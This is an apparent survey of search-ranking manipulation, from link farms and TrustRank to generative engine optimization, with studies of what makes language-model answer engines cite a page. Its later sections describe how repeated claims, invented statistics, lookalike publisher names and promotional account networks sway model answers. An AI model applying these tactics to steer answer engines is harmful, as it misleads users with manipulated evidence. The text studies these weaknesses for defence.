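For c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, this is about 460/N. If every page on the web has at least one outgoing link, the average score is 1/N, so the target scores about 460 times as much as an average page without any links from outside the farm. If the target linked to other people's sites instead of back to the farm, the c²p term would disappear and its score would be only about 128/N.

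Doubling the number of farm pages nearly doubles the score. In July 1996 the highest-scoring page in the data behind *The PageRank Citation Ranking* was Netscape's download page, at 11,589 times the average. By the formula above, a farm of about 25,000 pages would match that score. A spammer has to pay for domains and hosting, but software can write the pages.

Spammers can also combine their farms. Suppose two spammers, each with 1,000 farm pages, link their targets to each other instead of back to the farm pages. Each target's score rises from 460/N to 851/N. The two farms' total score stays the same, but less of it goes to pages that nobody is meant to visit. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that such alliances can rest on mutual benefit or on a contract between a client and a service provider. In their experience, spammers already used every technique in the paper.

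The same algebra helps catch link farms. An engine can recompute PageRank with the random jumps leading only to pages it knows to be good. A page that reputable sites link to keeps much of its score, while a farm's target loses nearly all of it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina tested this on the AltaVista search engine's August 2003 index. The method flagged about 25,000 of 31 million sites, and about 95% of the flagged sites were targets of very large farms.

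Other detectors looked for unnatural regularity, such as far too many pages with exactly the same number of links. They often missed the irregular link farms that more sophisticated spammers built. But spammers who avoid detection this way get a lower score for their target page than the best design would give it.

### Attack and repair

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, uses a similar calculation to rank sites. It starts with sites that a person has checked and passes trust from them along links. The trust weakens with each step and is divided among the links on a page. A spammer can't create trust by making a million pages, because none of them starts with any. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

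To choose the starting sites, Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for sites from which many others could be reached, and removed those that no major web directory listed. Gyöngyi then examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178. For the test, the team sorted the 31 million sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score. The first group contained 86 sites and the second 665. They checked 50 sites from each group, which gave 748 usable sites, 135 of them spam.

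Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second PageRank group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth groups. Sorting the sites by TrustRank instead left virtually no spam in the top five groups. Five years after Google's first papers, plain PageRank placed some spam very near the top, and TrustRank removed most of it using fewer than 200 hand-picked sites.

TrustRank also relies on a proxy. Its starting sites all belonged to an identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company, so a site's score partly measures its closeness to institutions. Good sites with few links are hard to tell from bad ones. A spammer can also get links from trusted sites, such as by posting on an unmoderated message board or by setting up a "honey pot", a useful resource, such as a copy of software documentation, that contains hidden links to spam.

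Google treats the clickable words of a link as a description of the page it leads to, because other people often describe a page more accurately than its owner does. *Manipulating search engine algorithms* (2007) examines how groups of people with real websites used this for a form of protest called Google bombing, in which they agreed to link to a page with the same words. In the best-known case, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to the official biography of George W. Bush, which became Google's first result for the phrase. Nobody paid for these links, but they didn't reflect the bloggers' opinion of the biography's quality. In January 2007, Google changed its algorithm so that such searches mostly returned discussions of the prank.

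In February 2011 *The New York Times* reported that the American department store J.C. Penney had ranked at or near the top of Google's results for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and many other searches for months, including the Christmas season. Somebody had paid for thousands of links to its site from hundreds of others, many of them unrelated to clothes or furniture. The company said it had not authorised the links and dismissed its SEO firm, and Google pushed its pages far down the results. Most searchers probably came to little harm, since J.C. Penney did sell dresses and bedding. But the case suggests that Google's defences could miss a large and rather crude scheme until a newspaper asked about it.

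**Content farms** such as Demand Media commissioned thousands of cheap articles a day on whatever people were searching for. The articles were original and on topic, which made them harder to condemn than link farms. Google's Panda update of February 2011 lowered the rank of sites with a lot of such material and, by Google's account, noticeably changed 11.8% of searches in the United States. Google's engineers told *Wired* that they had asked people to judge sites by questions such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card. The engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites people trusted from the rest. These features were a proxy for people's judgements, which were themselves a proxy for quality.

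In April 2012 Google released another update, Penguin, which demoted sites for keyword stuffing and unnatural links. Site owners worried that a rival might buy unnatural links to their sites to trigger a penalty. That October Google gave owners a tool for disowning links, and from 2016 Penguin mostly ignored bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to.

According to *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), Google changed its rankings in response to new technology and businesses' needs as well as cheating. One update, for example, favoured pages that worked well on mobile phones.

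### Product reviews in 2022 and 2023

By the early 2020s, many people were complaining that Google's results had become worse, especially for product searches. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested this complaint with 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", built from two public lists of product categories. They collected the top 20 results from Google (through Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They first did this in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They analysed 6.6 million results in total.

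Bevendorff and colleagues paid particular attention to affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader follows them and buys something. Honest reviewers use them too, but these links give a site a reason to work on its ranking rather than test products. For comparison, the researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that applies a simple keyword formula to ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages. They also sorted the most frequent sites into categories by hand, using "spam" for apparently machine-generated product lists with no genuine editorial content.

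| System | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like reviews | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| All English pages in ClueWeb22 | 2.35% | 7% | not measured |

The gap between 29% and 2.35% is less alarming than it looks, because people who search for the best headphones want reviews, and affiliate links are common in reviews. ChatNoir found fewer reviews than Google did. Dividing the first column by the second roughly adjusts for this and gives 0.54 for Google, 0.46 for ChatNoir and 0.71 for Bing. By this measure, Google was only slightly more prone to affiliate pages than ChatNoir, a simple engine, while Bing was clearly worse.

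ChatNoir returned a low share of spam even though it relies on keywords, a signal that publishers had ruined in the 1990s, and nobody polices its results. One likely reason, which Bevendorff and colleagues also suggest, is that publishers optimise their pages for Google and Bing, not for a university's research engine. A signal that has lost its value in one system may still be useful in another that publishers don't try to manipulate. ChatNoir's collection also contains only popular pages, which may have helped.

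Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, with a correlation of −0.99 between position and number of links. This correlation uses the average number of links at each position, so it can't predict where a particular page will rank, and it doesn't show that affiliate links raise a page's rank. Pages near the top were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive.

Over the year, Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking. Spam sites often vanished afterwards, and most of those that Bevendorff and colleagues identified were defunct by the end. After each update, the number of affiliate links on Google's result pages fell and then slowly rose again. On Bing, the pages with the most affiliate links improved most. Their number of links fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though from a very high level.

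The answer to the title's question was closer to "no" than many readers of the headline may have assumed. Google had improved somewhat on affiliate spam since the start of the study. Bevendorff and colleagues did find that text quality declined at all three engines, but they infer this largely from a falling ratio of different words to total words. That ratio also falls when texts get longer, so it is fairly weak evidence.

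Some of the practices they found soon had names in Google's rules. Several spam sites used domains that somebody had probably sold or hijacked, and magazines with a separate, low-quality review section seemed to do good business. In January 2024 Fortune (2024) reported on "SEO parasites" that exploited legitimate sites, with affiliate commissions as a motive. That March Google added three practices to its spam policies:

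- scaled content abuse, which is producing many pages mainly to influence rankings, whether people or software write them
- expired domain abuse, which is buying a lapsed domain to profit from its old reputation
- site reputation abuse, which is placing outside content on a respected site to borrow its rank.

Google expected these rules and some ranking changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and later reported a 45% reduction. Both are the company's own figures.

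Later evidence from outside Google is patchy. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a period with three core updates (broad changes to the ranking) and two spam updates. None seemed to have a large effect on the average quality of the sites in that study's results, though an average can hide changes for particular kinds of search. In a second study, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) examined YouTube reviews of several thousand products and judged at least a third of the videos spam or low quality, so the problem had spread beyond written pages.

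Search results may also be getting harder for outsiders to measure. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that, since September 2026, Google has shown altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. One company that sells such software estimated that this affected 5% to 20% of result pages, depending on the provider.

### Why did search remain useful?

Links stopped being neutral votes fairly early. A link may be a recommendation, an advertisement or part of a link farm, and Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages now use some form of SEO. A simple reading of Goodhart's law suggests that a search engine built on links should have failed by about 2005.

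One reason it didn't is that links were never the only signal. Google's first ranking function also used the words on the page, their position and size, their distance from one another and the text of incoming links. Brin and Page designed it so that no single factor could have too much influence. Repeating a word helped at first, but the benefit levelled off, so a page with a thousand mentions of "office chair" gained little over one with twenty. This limit protects against the extremal kind of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and using several signals means a spammer has to fake several things at once.

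Engineers also learned to give suspicious links less weight while still using links to rank pages, as TrustRank and the later version of Penguin do. In Hardt and colleagues' model, this makes it harder for the Contestant to influence the Jury with fake links, without much affecting genuine ones.

The third reason is policing. Gyöngyi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that search companies employed people to scan the web constantly for spam, and that this work was slow and very expensive but critical to the companies' success. The work never ends, because each fix changes what is profitable to fake. It is hard to know how much each of the three reasons contributed, because no popular search engine has gone without them long enough for a comparison.

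### How far does the parallel with answer engines go?

The parallel between link-based search and AI search is closest at retrieval. Google's AI features rely on its ordinary ranking systems, so a page that ranks higher because of bought links is also more likely to reach the language model. It is less clear how much links matter once the model has the pages.

The link farm has a modern counterpart. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped a network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients on three Chinese platforms. They attribute 466,357 of these articles to 1,985 accounts. They also asked nine answer engines questions that the network targets. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed a page to it. Like a page in a link farm, a single account has little value by itself. On Bilibili,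 one of the platforms, the accounts had a median of nine followers.

Tang and colleagues identified the accounts much as engineers had identified link farms, by looking for patterns that independent writers would be unlikely to produce. For example, several accounts would write about the same obscure brand within a day of each other or use identical titles. Google has again begun updating its defenses, and its spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers (Ticong (2026), in *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*).

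But the Chinese network doesn't need links. A link farm has to make a page look popular, whereas these accounts only have to publish a readable article on a platform the engines retrieve pages from. Much of what the model then weighs is in the text, which the publisher controls. In this respect, answer engines are closer to keyword-era search than to PageRank. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* argued against relying on authors' descriptions of their own pages because many "would simply claim that their pages were all the best". A company that ranks its own chair first in a list of the best office chairs is making this kind of claim, and an answer engine may retrieve the list as evidence.

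Policing is probably harder too. Google can demote an entire spam site, but a promotional article on Bilibili shares its domain with many honest ones, and a new account is easy to create. Tang and colleagues conclude that judging each article's text isn't enough, and that a proper defence also needs information about accounts and platforms. The platform's operator has most of that information. Baidu runs both a publishing platform and an answer engine, so its engine could in principle use the platform's data, but an engine that searches other companies' platforms may have only public information.

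Unlike link analysis, language models can take a page's content into account. Potthast (2025), in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, suggests that search providers may already screen product pages by strict quality criteria before passing them to the model, though little is known about this. But careful-looking text used to be decent evidence of care because writing it took effort, and Potthast points out how heavily the information society relied on that difficulty. The effort gave readers some protection, much as the cost of buying links was supposed to protect PageRank. Now anyone can use a language model to produce a detailed, well-organised review of a chair with almost no effort.

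## What makes a language model cite one page rather than another?

Consultants in generative engine optimization (GEO) often recommend adding an FAQ section, a summary box, a named author and schema.org markup, which is code that labels the parts of a page for machines. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested this advice on 158,099 answers containing 468,037 citations and found little support for it. The results returned by the engine's own search mattered far more.

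In one study, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answered the same questions every day for 90 days, from late June to late September 2026. Of the questions, 651 were about home internet in the United States, where a few large brands dominate, and 55 were about software that helps architects, engineers and builders write proposals, a market of small vendors. On home internet, ChatGPT cited an average of two pages per answer and gave 64% of its citations to the providers' own websites. Gemini cited ten pages per answer, mostly from third parties, and Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

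### Comparing pages on the same website

A page on a popular website tends to get more citations than one on an obscure website, whatever the page's layout. Chen and Koudas therefore compared each page only with other pages on the same site. This completely changed the result for the features that consultants recommend.

| Feature | Difference in citations, all pages compared | Difference in citations, same website only |
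|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema.org markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the figures in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column is.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. FAQ blocks appear on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23% in the least-cited quarter. In a hypothetical example, a popular site and an obscure one have 100 pages each. On the popular site, 43 pages have an FAQ block and average 19 citations, while the other 57 average 20. On the obscure site, 23 pages have one and average 9.5 citations, while the other 77 average 10. FAQ pages get 5% fewer citations than other pages on each site. But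 across all 200 pages, they average 15.7 citations against 14.3 for the rest, or 10% more, because most of them are on the popular site.

The only features that held up were those measuring how well a page matched the question. Chen and Koudas used embeddings to measure how close a page's title and paragraphs were in meaning to any of the questions. A page whose best paragraph matched one standard deviation better had 15.5% more citations than other pages on its site, and a better-matching title was associated with 14.1% more. These associations may not be causal, because pages on the same site can differ in unmeasured ways. Matching also seems to matter more for which questions a page is cited for than for how often it is cited for each one.

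All the page features together explained only 3.4% of the variation in citations between pages on the same site. Chen and Koudas estimate that day-to-day chance makes up only about 10% of the variation, because each page's citation counts on odd and even days had a correlation of 0.82. Most of the variation therefore came from something else that caused the engines to return to the same pages.

### What the engine's search returns

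To look for it, they sent the home internet questions through the engines' programming interfaces again, 13 times on 11 days, and recorded the searches. ChatGPT's interface shows the queries the model writes and the ranked list of pages that come back. All 22,315 web addresses ChatGPT cited had appeared in its search results. For a typical question, it consulted 26 pages and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its list, 12% of those in sixth to tenth place and 3.5% of those in eleventh to twentieth.

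Among pages on the same website, how often the search returned a page and how often it placed the page in the top five explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations. Page features explained 2.8%. In the smaller software market, the figures were 30% and 10%, but there were too few pages to be confident of the difference.

The 32% figure shows where the selection happens, but not why the search favours particular pages. Some relationship was inevitable, because a page has to be retrieved before ChatGPT can cite it. A page's rank had a correlation of only 0.20 with its similarity in meaning to the engine's queries, and of 0.08 with keyword matching. Most of the ranking depends on signals that Chen and Koudas couldn't observe. Publishers can't observe them either, which makes them harder to game for now, though Hardt and colleagues' doubts about secrecy as a defence apply here too.

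The results also keep changing. ChatGPT rewrites a question every time, and two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their search queries. After ten weeks, 14% of the within-site variation in ChatGPT's citations persisted. A publisher's findings in July about which pages ChatGPT cites may be out of date by September.

A high rank on Google doesn't guarantee that a language model will retrieve a page. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there. Of the pages Gemini cited, 93% were also missing, even though Gemini uses Google Search. Google says its AI features rely on its core ranking systems. That may be true of AI Overviews, but it doesn't mean Gemini will cite the pages a Google user would see.

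Links still have some influence, at least on Gemini. Pages with one standard deviation more sites linking to them had 34% more citations from Gemini but only 4% more from ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas counted the links after the citations, so they can't rule out that some pages gained links because AI answers had cited them.

### Source order and brand names

The order in which a model receives pages can affect which ones it cites. Chen and Koudas gave the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated them so that every source appeared in every position. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers regardless of its position. A high rank in ChatGPT's search therefore helps a page reach the model and, by putting it near the top of the list, makes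 the model more likely to cite it.

Brand names affected how the models ranked products even when the facts were identical. The models ranked five products from profiles of equal length, with the brand names either visible or hidden. Rankings change a little when the same prompt is repeated, so Chen and Koudas used that variation as the baseline. Showing the brand names changed a product's chance of reaching the top three 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did for ChatGPT's model, and 3.3 times as much for Gemini's. Spectrum, a cable company, became 33 percentage points less likely to reach the top three with ChatGPT's model once its name was visible, while Google Fiber became 12 points more likely. In a further test, they told the models that the names were random and carried no information, but the same profile still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39%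 under another.

A brand's familiarity also affects ChatGPT's search queries. ChatGPT included a brand in its queries 67% of the time if its model would have recommended that brand without searching, compared with 11% for other brands. This fits the small sample of conversations that Mohanadasan examined. When ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question hadn't named, no cited page supported the mention 46% of the time. Evidence mattered much more for the software vendors, which were mostly unfamiliar to the model. A cited third-party page that named a vendor multiplied the odds of a mention in the answer by about 40, compared with about four for the internet providers.

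An earlier experiment with GPT-4o had a similar result. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues swapped two names throughout the text the model had retrieved and asked it to rank the entities again. The average entity moved 4.6 places in rankings of little-known entities, such as family law firms in Toronto, and 2.6 places in rankings of well-known ones, such as popular car brands. If ErgoChair is obscure, a few web pages about it could determine whether Alice hears of it, whereas what the model learned in training partly protects a famous competitor.

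Chen and Koudas tested small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and larger ones may respond differently to order and names. They also reached the engines through programming interfaces, which may not behave like the consumer apps. They run the platform that collected the answers, and the questions served the organisations that use it, so the questions are not a sample of what the public asks.

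### Which sites do answer engines cite?

Google's ordinary results are a useful baseline. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They measured the overlap between each pair of source lists by dividing the number of pages the lists shared by the total number of distinct pages across the two. For example, two nine-page lists with three pages in common would score 0.2. Although Google makes all three systems, the average score was only 0.18 for AI Overviews and Google Search, 0.16 for Gemini and Google Search, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini.

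Google's AI products list different sources from its ordinary search, but their lists aren't necessarily worse. On a sample of 100 queries, Google's and Bing's results overlapped even less. The AI lists did contain fewer well-known sites. Google's top result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 53% of queries, compared with 40% for AI Overviews and 33% for Gemini. Both AI systems were also less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational sites, and AI Overviews favoured YouTube and other Google pages.

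For queries about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues checked the sources against an outside service that rates news sites. The share with a questionable rating was 10.6% for Google Search, 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. The service had ratings for only about half the sources, and the gap between Google Search and AI Overviews is small. Gemini's share may be higher partly because *The New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and 18 other major publishers block the crawler that lets Gemini use their pages. Gemini never cited any of them.

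Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, also found that, on average, 53% of the websites used by AI Overviews were absent from Google's top ten results and 27% from its top 100. An AI Overview can therefore cite a good specialist site that wouldn't appear on a page of ten links, or a site that nobody has had reason to check. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries two months later, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% in ordinary search.

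OpenAI's models have tended to cite different kinds of sites from Google's. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 queries to GPT-4o-mini with web search. Encyclopedias and other reference sites received 27% of its citations, compared with about 10% in both AI Overviews and Google Search. Social media and forums received 0.1%, compared with 8.5% in AI Overviews and 13.4% in Google Search. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports a similar result for people seeking advice, with 18 of 4,932 citations from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 leading to Reddit. In Chen and Koudas's data, Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations. A Reddit post written to promote a chair might therefore reach Gemini's users but few of ChatGPT's.

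Official sites can receive a large share of an engine's citations even when the engine uses them less than Google does. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of several engines, found that Wikipedia was the most cited website and that government sites received a third of the citations to the 25 most cited sites. Almost none of those 25 sites belonged to news organisations.

The mix also depends on what the user is trying to do. Chen, Wang and colleagues classified the sources cited for 300 queries about consumer electronics. When the user was comparing products, between 59% and 86% of the AI systems' citations were to independent media and review sites. When the user wanted to buy something, between 52% and 68% were to companies' own sites. If the same holds for furniture, Alice's request for the best chair would mostly bring up reviews, and ErgoChair's own pages would matter more once she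 asked where to buy one.

### Do models weigh credibility or only relevance?

A page can match a question perfectly and still be wrong. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of whether models take this into account. They collected real web passages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which answer it gave. Then they edited the passages. The model agreed with a passage substantially more often when the passage began with a sentence stating that it was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made the model agree with the passage less often.

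That experiment used models from 2023, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, and didn't tell them who had published each passage. Later tests named the publisher, and it made a clear difference. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

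Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that an outlet's name could influence a model's choice more than the article's content. They gave models three articles about each of 3,855 news events and asked them to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose, and larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones. Telling a model not to favour any outlet had little effect. Publisher names made much less difference in Chen and Koudas's product rankings, probably because an outlet's reputation is more relevant to choosing a news story than to comparing broadband. Khan and colleagues also note that models treat similar-looking names and addresses alike, which could help an impostor.

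Language models are better at choosing the more reliable of two sources than at rejecting an unreliable one when they have nothing else. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models questions about fictional disasters, crimes and government agencies, along with documents in the style of various websites. When an encyclopedia article and a piece of fan fiction disagreed, models usually followed the encyclopedia, and those that reason step by step before answering did best. When models had only the fan fiction or another unreliable text, and were told to answer "I don't know" unless a source was clearly trustworthy, every model failed more than 35% of the time. Most repeated the unreliable claim nearly every time. The models could identify the better sources when asked, but often didn't use that knowledge. Having only unreliable sources is equivalent to a data void on the web,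 a topic on which little or no reliable content exists.

Repetition can also override credibility. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from a government source and a social media account, then included the account's claim twice. All 13 models switched to the repeated claim, even though both copies came from the same account. When the claim appeared only once but came from two accounts, the models mostly stayed with the government source. The models seem to have responded more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it. The Chinese network of promotional accounts that Tang and colleagues mapped produces this kind of repetition at scale, although a search engine that removes duplicates before the model reads them would reduce the effect.

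Appearing rigorous now also seems to make a source more influential, which it did not in Wan and colleagues' test. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources offered conflicting estimates. In one version, a source claimed to have measured customer retention in a sample of 2,400 and reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a sample that size, the interval should be about 3.5 to 4 points wide. Across this and two other scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a sensible description of methods raised the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Yet when the models reviewed the retention claim by itself, they nearly always found the error.

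Detailed instructions to check the numbers made some of the models more suspicious of impossible statistics, but also of valid ones. Technical jargon from the wrong field, however, had almost no effect on their estimates. Someone faking a study therefore has to know roughly what a proper study in the field looks like, but they can get that from a language model.

The most recent models differ widely in how much they use a source's track record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, along with how often each source had been right before. Most of the stronger models could identify the source with the better record almost every time. The researchers then swapped the records and measured how far the models' choices followed. The effect was 0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B, 6 for GPT-5.4, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 88 for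 Kimi-K2.6 and 100 for GPT-6 Sol. A current model can therefore choose between conflicting sources entirely by their credibility when it has their records. The researchers supplied those records, but a web page rarely comes with a verified history of its publisher's mistakes.

### Which signals are cheap to imitate?

The table sets what these experiments found against a rough judgement of what it would cost a publisher to fake each signal.

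| Signal | Observed effect | Evidence | Cost of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that matches the question | More citations | Chen and Koudas | Low: rewrite a title and a paragraph |
| FAQ blocks and markup | No clear effect within a site | Chen and Koudas | Low, with little to gain |
| A repeated claim | Can outweigh an official source | Schuster and colleagues | Low: publish copies |
| Statistics and a plausible method | Impossible figures work nearly as well as valid ones | Pradhan and Goley | Low: invent them |
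| A respected publisher's name | Changes which article a model chooses | Khan and colleagues | Low for a lookalike, high for the real name |
| Mentions on third-party pages | Many more mentions of little-known vendors | Chen and Koudas | Low on open platforms, high in edited publications |
| Links from other sites | More citations from Gemini, few more from ChatGPT | Chen and Koudas | Moderate: links cost money |
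| A brand or site the model already knows | More searches, citations and mentions | Chen and Koudas | High: years of coverage |
| A record of accuracy | Ranges from none to decisive | Zhang and colleagues | High, if somebody independent keeps the record |

Only the record of accuracy, among the signals that are hard to fake, directly concerns truth. Familiarity mostly reflects size and age, so an engine that relied on it would be harder to manipulate but would also miss a new reviewer who had tested every chair. None of these experiments measured whether an engine is more likely to cite a reviewer who has tested the products.

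## Does optimising a page for AI citation work, and does it improve the page?

Rewriting a page can give it a larger share of an AI answer, but the gain is much less certain than early publicity for GEO suggested. The engine has to retrieve the page first, and the gain shrinks as competitors rewrite their pages too. Some of the edits that work also help readers, but others only make the page look better supported than it is.

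### The founding experiment

A written answer has no numbered list of results, so Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, had to define visibility before they could test ways to increase it. They used the share of an answer's words that cite a page. When a sentence cites two pages, each gets half of its words. Readers are more likely to see the start of an answer, so a sentence s with |s| words counts for

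|s| · e^(−pos(s)/n)

where pos(s) is the sentence's position and n is the number of sentences. Aggarwal and colleagues then scaled the scores so that the pages behind each answer add up to 100%. Suppose an answer has four equally long sentences that each cite a different page. Every page supports 25% of the words, but after the weighting the first page has 35% and the last has 17%.

"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested nine kinds of rewriting on 1,000 queries. For each query, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the text of Google's top five results and wrote an answer with citations. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered again. Adding quotations raised the page's average share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, a 41% relative gain. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, making the text more fluent to 24.7%, and adding references to sources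 to 24.6%. Technical terms, simpler language and a more authoritative tone helped less, and unusual words hardly helped at all. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered its share to 17.7%.

This is the source of the widely repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, notes that people often present the figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The figure measures the gain in a page's share of the answer text when the page is already one of five given to the model. It doesn't mean 40% more readers or a 40% better chance of retrieval. In a smaller test on Perplexity, adding quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%, but Aggarwal and colleagues uploaded the pages as files, so that test didn't measure retrieval either.

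### What later tests found

A rewrite that makes a model more likely to cite a page it is given can still reduce the page's citations if search then ranks the page lower. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents in which a page must rank high enough in a search, and then in a second ranking, before the model can cite it. Rewriting only the body text made pages about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 and 16% less likely to remain in the top ten after the second ranking. Citations fell by 6%.

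*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) kept the set of pages fixed but used a wider range of queries, about 1,900. Half of its six domains involved recommending products and half answering questions. Puerto and colleagues measured how many places a page rose in the order of citations. Out of 54 combinations of method and domain, three showed a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The three improvements were all in product recommendation and came from two methods that Puerto and colleagues had added themselves.

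The best method put a summary for language models at the top of the page. For retail products, it raised a page by an average of 0.36 places, but 61% of pages didn't move and 13% fell. Moving an unedited page to the top of the list that the model received raised it by 2.77 places. This fits Chen and Koudas's evidence that an engine's search results matter far more than the page features consultants recommend. Other results are more favourable. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), five of 15 page features, including an early summary, inline citations and statistics, significantly increased retrieval and citation.

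Puerto and colleagues say their results differ from the founding experiment's mainly because of the choice of metric, since a page can supply more of an answer's words without the model citing it any earlier. That is probably part of the reason. They also argue that the founding experiment's position-weighted scores agree with their findings, since those scores are lower than the plain word counts. This is less convincing, because quotations raised both by about 40%.

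Newer models may be another reason. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond the Vacuum*, 2026) retested the nine methods with gpt-oss-120b, using a very similar weighted share as the measure. Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, 2026) retested them with GPT-4.1 mini and counted how often the engine cited the page at all.

| Rewriting method | Share of answer, Aggarwal and colleagues | Share of answer, Sourirajan and colleagues | Citation rate, Tian and colleagues |
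|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 20.0% | 56.6% |
| Quotations | 27.2% | 22.0% | 59.0% |
| Statistics | 25.2% | 23.1% | 60.5% |
| Fluency | 24.7% | 21.9% | 60.6% |
| References to sources | 24.6% | 21.7% | 60.5% |
| Technical terms | 22.7% | 21.4% | 55.8% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% | 22.0% | 71.1% |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3% | 21.0% | 59.1% |
| Unusual words | 20.5% | 20.2% | 57.8% |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7% | 20.5% | 62.4% |

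The relative gain from quotations fell from 41% to about 10%, and the gain from statistics from 31% to 15%. Sourirajan and colleagues told their rewriting model not to invent quotations or figures, which may account for some of the drop. In the last column, simpler language did far better than any method that adds evidence, so a publisher who followed the 2023 ranking would have prioritised the wrong methods.

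### Six publishers and three citations

Suppose an AI search engine will cite three of six equally good pages about office chairs. It first picks pages that their publishers have rewritten for it, and otherwise chooses at random.

| Publishers who rewrite | Chance of a citation for those who rewrite | Chance for those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 100% | 25% |
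| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 6 | 50% | – |

Whatever the others do, rewriting raises a publisher's chance of a citation by at least 50 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than half of what a citation is worth. All six publishers therefore rewrite, and each has the same 50% chance as before but has also paid for the rewriting.

Puerto and colleagues found this pattern when they increased the number of rewritten pages from one in ten to all ten. Early adopters gained most, and the average gain shrank towards zero, partly because ten pages can't all move up the same list. Real publishers face the same limit whenever an engine cites only a few pages. But if the rewriting makes all six chair pages clearer, Alice gets a better answer even though no publisher gains a citation.

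Publishers who leave their pages unedited can lose share in AI answers when rivals optimise theirs. In tests by Sourirajan and colleagues, five pages shared each answer. An unedited page's share fell from 20.0% when its rivals were also unedited to an average of 18.0% across different levels of competition. When all four rivals had been rewritten, a page that used any one of the standard methods did worse than an unedited page had done before any pages were rewritten. Some publishers may therefore take up GEO only to avoid falling behind.

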